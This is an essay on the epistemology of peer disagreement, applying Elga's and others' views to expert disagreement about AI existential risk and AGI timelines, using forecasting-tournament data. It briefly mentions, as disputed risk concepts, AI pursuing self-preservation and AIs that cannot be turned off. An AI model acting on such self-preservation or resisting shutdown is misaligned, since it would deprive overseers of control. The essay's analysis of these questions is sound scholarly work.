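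How much weight a majority deserves depends on how independent its members' opinions are. Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, imagines a group of advisors who always end up agreeing with one another. The first one who disagrees with you should move you, but the second shouldn't move you further, because you could have predicted that disagreement from the first. Kelly credits Hartry Field with observing that if you know two people will respond to the evidence in the same way, you should count their agreement once, even if they have never met. If the 99 people in the example belong to three schools of thought, each always unanimous, you effectively have three opinions, and the majority is right only about 65 percent of the time.

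On Elga's account of Ann, the people you count as peers on political and moral questions mostly think like you, so their judgments are less likely to be independent of yours or of each other's. Your own thinking will therefore count for more than 1/100, as Elga wants. But when your peers agree with you, as they usually will, their agreement should reassure you much less than agreement from the same number of independent peers would.

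The poll would also be a poor substitute for thinking. If everyone waited for the results, nobody would have an independent judgment to report.

### Applying the view to itself

Able philosophers disagree about the equal weight view. If they are peers, anyone who holds the view seems to have to become less confident in it. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that this makes the view incoherent. He first circulated the argument in 2007, and he interprets the view as splitting the difference.

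Apollo has recently become convinced of the equal weight view. He and his friend Telemachus disagree about whether an injured baseball star will play that day. Apollo's credence is 0.7, which is what the evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3, so Apollo moves to 0.5. Then he learns that Telemachus and another friend reject the equal weight view in favor of the right-reasons view. He considers the two of them peers of himself and the friend who convinced him, so his credence in the equal weight view also falls to 0.5. His credence that the star will play should be 0.5 if the equal weight view is correct and 0.7 if the right-reasons view is correct. Since he now thinks the two views equally likely, 0.6 seems a sensible compromise, but the equal weight view requires 0.5.

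Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, considers whether a conciliationist called Connie could keep adjusting her confidence in conciliationism until it matches what the view recommends. She starts out at 0.99, meets an equally confident opponent, and drops to about 0.5. Since she now half believes that she should have stood firm, she goes back up to about 0.75. That makes her trust conciliation more, so she comes down to about 0.62, and so on. Matt Weiner found that the adjustments settle at 2/3 for someone who starts out certain. But Christensen thinks there is something wrong with the procedure, because the more Connie trusts her view, the more it pushes her to doubt it.

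Elga came to think that the self-defeat objection succeeds against any view on which you should shift your opinion toward a respected advisor's, whatever the subject. He compares such a view to *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products. Suppose it recommended toaster X but also recommended following a rival magazine that says to buy only toaster Y. Readers couldn't follow all of its advice. Similarly, a fundamental rule for forming beliefs can't coherently direct you to follow a competing rule.

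His solution is to make an exception. You should give ground on almost every subject, but you should be certain about the right way to respond to disagreement. It seems arbitrary to listen to your peers about politics and the weather but not about a difficult question in philosophy. Elga answers with an imaginary letter to *Consumer Reports* from a reader who complains that the magazine has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. The editors can reply that they have no choice, because they can't consistently recommend certain toasters while rating a magazine with contrary recommendations higher. The same constraint applies to any fundamental rule, so he thinks the exception isn't a special favor to his own view.

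The editors' reply shows that a magazine must rank itself first to be consistent, but it gives readers no reason to choose that magazine, since its rivals' editors can give the same reply. A rule of never changing one's view when others disagree is also consistent.

Weatherson objects that Elga has put the exception in the wrong place. Suppose everyone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. A says it holds four pieces of fruit, and B says five. C and D then disagree about how A should respond to B. If all four count each other as peers, Elga's rule requires A to give some ground to B, but C should give none to D. Yet A's answer is obvious, while C's is a hard philosophical judgment of the kind people often get wrong. The example is a little unfair to Elga, who says in his 2007 paper that you may not count a friend as a peer if she denies that 1 + 1 = 2. That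 would let A hold firm, but it doesn't explain why C should give no ground to D.

Christensen makes a similar complaint. The arguments for Elga's exception are as intricate as any in philosophy, and a person who is only moderately reliable about philosophy has no reason to think they are especially reliable about this. They also have no independent grounds for supposing that they got lucky this time and their opponents didn't. Conciliatory views were meant to rule out the stubbornness of being certain anyway.

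Bogardus (2009) offers a bolder defense in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*. He argues that we can see some truths directly, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and needn't become less confident in them when someone denies them. He thinks the equal weight view becomes obvious in this way on reflection, though less obvious than simple sums. This is hard to accept, because many specialists have studied the view for years and rejected it. They could claim to see that it is false, and the proposal gives an outsider no way to tell whose insight is real.

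### Christensen's defense of modesty

Christensen begins his answer by observing that the self-defeat objection would refute far too many principles. Suppose you think about a complex question for ten minutes and reach an answer, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it long and hard and have all independently reached the opposite answer. Surely you should become less confident. But the question could have been whether the principle behind that judgment is true, and then following the principle would mean doubting it. Kelly's Total Evidence View has the same problem, since it also gives disagreement some weight. So does any general rule that you should lose confidence in an opinion on learning that someone brainwashed you into it.

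He also finds a hidden premise in the objection. Suppose that disagreement among philosophers lowers your credence in a theory from 0.9 to 0.52, and that you then lose confidence in conciliation itself. You could keep your credence in the theory at 0.52 and still have followed the conciliatory rule both times, without contradiction. This seems wrong only because we also think that a person's confidence in a claim should fit their opinion of how well the evidence supports it. Christensen calls this a level-connection ideal. Conciliationists can't easily drop it, because it explains why a peer's dissent, which suggests that you have misread the evidence, should change your confidence.

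So he keeps both ideals, level-connection and respect for evidence of your own mistakes, and accepts that they sometimes conflict. When they do, you will fall short of one of them whatever you believe. He argues that we need to allow for such conflicts anyway. A doctor who makes a correct diagnosis and then realizes that she is badly short of sleep should become less confident, even though her confidence will then be lower than the symptoms and test results support.

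One drawback is that rational belief no longer fits a neat theory. If an expert logician tells you that a logical truth isn't one, your most reasonable credence in it may be below 1, which violates the laws of probability. Christensen also admits that people could appeal to conflicting ideals to excuse any inconsistency. He answers that the conflicts arise only when people reflect critically on their own thinking, and that some ways of resolving them are still irrational.

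Christensen doesn't give a rule for resolving these conflicts, and he doubts that there is a tidy one. If Apollo stays at 0.5 about the baseball star, he goes against his own doubts about the equal weight view. If he moves to 0.6, he gives Telemachus less weight than that view requires. Leaving this choice unresolved is still easier to accept than Elga's solution, which tells Apollo to give way to Telemachus about baseball but to be certain of his own view about the epistemology of disagreement.

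## Applying the view to experts who disagree about AI risk and timelines

Elga's paper doesn't mention AI. Most attempts to apply ideas like his to AI come from forecasters and forum writers. They usually have in mind an outsider who has read some of the arguments and knows that better-informed people disagree. Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, vary enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, who puts it at effectively zero.

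### Deferring to a class of experts

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for more deference than Elga does. Lewis thinks that on almost any question your credence should follow the balance of opinion among your peers and superiors, with your own conviction counting for no more than any one peer's. He calls this view epistemic modesty.

In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, who knows only those two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are peers, should settle on 0.6. If the same thing happened with 10,000 trees, Lewis argues, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging than by favoring either of them. Adam and Beatrice should therefore average their credences too. If Adam then moved back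 toward his own reading of the leaves, he would be counting that reading twice.

Elga lets you decide who your peers are, which is how Ann can conclude that Beth isn't one. This is much harder on Lewis's view, which is that you should find the group that plausibly knows most about the question, believe what its members agree on, and have little confidence in any answer if they disagree. If you think ideology has biased economists, you also have to explain why it hasn't biased you, and why your lack of bias outweighs their knowledge of economics.

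For AI, it isn't obvious which group that is. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, safety researchers know the arguments about risk, and superforecasters, who are selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, know how to forecast. Lewis gives a similar case from the early 1940s. Experts on explosives would probably have denied that vastly more powerful explosives were coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said they were. He admits that choosing between such groups can start to look like judging the question for yourself.

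You might also think an expert's arguments should sometimes change how you rate that expert. Suppose you consider Geoff and Hilda equally reliable about whether sleeping pills work, and Geoff then starts giving homeopathic arguments. You would never have counted a known homeopath as your peer, so it seems arbitrary to keep treating Geoff as a peer.

That is a good objection to a rule that ignores arguments completely, but Elga can accept it. Before the discussion, you could have said that anyone who relied on homeopathy would probably be wrong about a drug, just as you could have said that a diner whose share exceeds the whole bill has probably made a mistake. Giving an expert less weight is harder to justify when their argument seems weak to you only because you take the other side. In Field's survey of AI experts, 35 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while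 the safety researchers disagreed strongly. A safety researcher who gave colleagues less weight for believing we can always turn AIs off would be using one of the disputed points against them.

### Rating one advisor by past predictions

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the case that AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he was publicly treating that outcome as virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

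Garfinkel's clearest evidence is two predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the world would arrive by 2010. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Under Elga's formula, you can use failures like these because you can recognize them without an opinion on AI risk today.

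Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky treated incomplete arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive. This complaint is much less useful to someone following Elga, because you have to assess the disputed arguments to decide whether Yudkowsky overrated them. Garfinkel tells readers to disregard the example if they find his criticisms of the arguments unfair.

He admits that he cherry-picked the predictions, and that a fuller list would look better. There is also no other person's record to compare them with. Elga asks who would probably be right if two people disagreed, so you need the records of both people, and a researcher who never made dramatic predictions has had few chances to be badly wrong.

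An advisor with a proven habit of overconfidence can still be worth listening to. If the things they call 90 percent likely happen half the time, you can treat their "90 percent" as 50 percent. Elga's formula allows this because it doesn't require you to take an advisor's number at face value.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project from April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all such experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

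The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These were the median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the small movement wasn't all due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release.

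Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups differed in general outlook. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the idea that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

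This disagreement seems more like Ann and Beth's than like one between two people multiplying numbers. A skeptic who sets aside the assumption that change is slow, and everything that depends on it, may have little left to judge a concerned opponent's reliability by. If participants didn't count each other as peers, Elga's view doesn't imply that they should have converged.

But the two sides share more than Ann and Beth do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that opponents in the debate about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and rarely over current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about questions such as how fast it will improve and whether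 we could recover from a failure.

Unlike moral views about abortion, forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong in a straightforward way, but this can take decades. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions, whether evaluators would find that AI could operate and survive on its own, to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

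### What number would a compromise give?

An outsider who wants a single number could average the final medians, 0.12 percent for the skeptics and 20 percent for the concerned group, and get about 10 percent. The geometric mean of their odds, about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, is about 1 to 58, or 1.7 percent. The shortcut that Easwaran and colleagues proposed multiplies the odds and gives 0.03 percent. This is lower than either group's estimate because the shortcut treats the two opinions as separate pieces of evidence against a catastrophe.

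Elga's view prescribes none of these rules, because what matters is your prior credence that each group would be right. If you simplify by assuming that one of the two estimates is the right one to have, that prior credence fixes your credence in a catastrophe:

| Chance that the concerned group is right | Your credence in a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 5% | 1% |

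The simple average suits someone who considers the groups equally reliable, and 1.7 percent suits someone who thinks the concerned group has only about an 8 percent chance of being right. Choosing an averaging rule can therefore commit you to an opinion about which group to trust.

The table also shows that a very low credence is hard to reach. To get below 1 percent, you have to be more than 95 percent sure that the skeptics are right, for reasons independent of the disputed arguments.

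### What track records show

The obvious independent reason would be a better record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute later scored the 38 questions whose outcomes were known, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The largest gap between groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, a small difference that could easily have been due to chance.

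Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did worse. Four of the questions covered scores on three AI tests and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6 percent chance, and superforecasters had given them 9.7 percent.

Each of the four results favors the experts by between two and four to one. The results aren't independent, since all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Their combined ratio should therefore be much closer to that of a single result than to the roughly 65 to 1 they would give if they were independent.

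The experts may also expect technology to advance quickly. They overestimated progress in clean energy by more than the superforecasters did. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

More recent results on AI support the same conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened, and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. In a survey from December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium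 Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

You might respect superforecasters in general but trust them less about AI, just as you might trust a friend's reasoning except in hot weather. But being right about the speed of AI progress doesn't make someone right about the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions that had been resolved with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the others.

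The speed of AI progress still has some bearing on the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10 percent if progress was rapid, so that AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. So if you trust the panel and become convinced that AI is on the rapid path, you should probably worry more. The figures don't help you choose between two people who both expect rapid progress and disagree about what it will lead to.

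### When will advanced AI arrive?

That survey was the ninth wave of a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the eighth wave, run in April and May 2026 and reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost at most five times as much as human labor.

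Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 as the date and the median superforecaster gave 2047. In each group, the median probability that AGI arrives before 2100 was 80 percent. Someone who accepted both median expert answers would therefore put only a 40 percent chance on AGI by 2050, and their probability would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s.

The question also asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI existed, so someone who expected AGI in 2040 but thought colleagues would be slow to admit it should have given a later date. The institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after a reader noticed that it had presented a similar question as a direct forecast.

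Other forecasters expect powerful AI far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone differs from the panel's, but the difference in definitions can't account for a gap of two decades.

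Their record deserves some weight. Several of them worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speedup in AI research that they now think has happened. They were right to change their minds quickly, but it is hard to know how stable the new dates are.

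### Why it isn't enough to count experts

Experts and superforecasters gave similar median forecasts, 2050 and 2047, but individual forecasts varied widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from individual experts' own uncertainty.

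The median forecast in an older survey of AI researchers conceals wide disagreement. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, the median researcher thought there was a 20 percent chance that it would be feasible to automate all jobs or tasks by 2048. A quarter of the researchers put the chance below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent. Lewis's rule implies that you should have little confidence in any particular date.

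A large group of experts may also have only a few independent opinions among them, and Condorcet's result depends on the number of independent opinions. The November forecasters work together, share a model, and name a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, as the biggest reason they changed their minds. If METR made a mistake, it could have misled all of them. Garfinkel worries about "deference cascades", in which people adopt a prominent thinker's view from others who adopted it before them. In the 2023 project, one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their minds about AI risk was whether their peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this is mostly because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal surprising new information, but it could also be social pressure.

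Modesty can make this worse. In Lewis's example, Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's and Charlie's independent credences are both 0.4, so the average is about 0.53. If Beatrice first moves to 0.6 out of respect for Adam and reports that instead, the average rises to 0.6, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times. Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, your credence "by my lights" and your credence "all things considered", and usually publishing the first. Few surveys of AI experts specify which one respondents should give.

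Counting also assumes that the experts have heard the same arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly machine-learning researchers, and 111 answered. About 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence," the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the 63 percent figure.) The people least worried about AI were the least familiar with ideas like this.

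If a doubter hasn't met an argument, the question is what they would think if someone told them, as with the forecaster and the seeded clouds. Field's result doesn't show that they would become worried, since people who are already worried may be the ones who read about AI safety. The sample was also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship. The skeptics in the 2023 project learned the other side's arguments and barely changed their views. Ignorance of the arguments may therefore explain some of the doubt among machine-learning researchers, but it can't explain much of those skeptics' doubt.

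### From a probability to a decision

Suppose all this leaves you with a probability of AI catastrophe between 1.7 and 10 percent. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would lower that probability by 1 percentage point if the true figure were 10 percent, and by 0.17 points if it were 1.7 percent. If the precaution is cheap, it is worth taking either way, but if it is expensive, or if the same money could reduce the risk of a pandemic, the sixfold difference could change whether you should take it.

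Some of the skeptics in the 2023 project thought the dispute over numbers mattered less than people assume. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high". That skeptic and a concerned opponent could agree about what governments should do without either changing their estimate. They would still have to agree on which policies would help, which they can't infer from their credences in catastrophe.

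A compromise between timelines can be misleading. If one group of experts predicts 2027 and another predicts 2050, the average is a date in the late 2030s that neither group considers most likely. A government that planned for that date would be about a decade late if the first group is right, and might have spent a decade on the wrong precautions if the second is. It would do better to consider what it would regret in each case and to start early on whatever takes longest to prepare.
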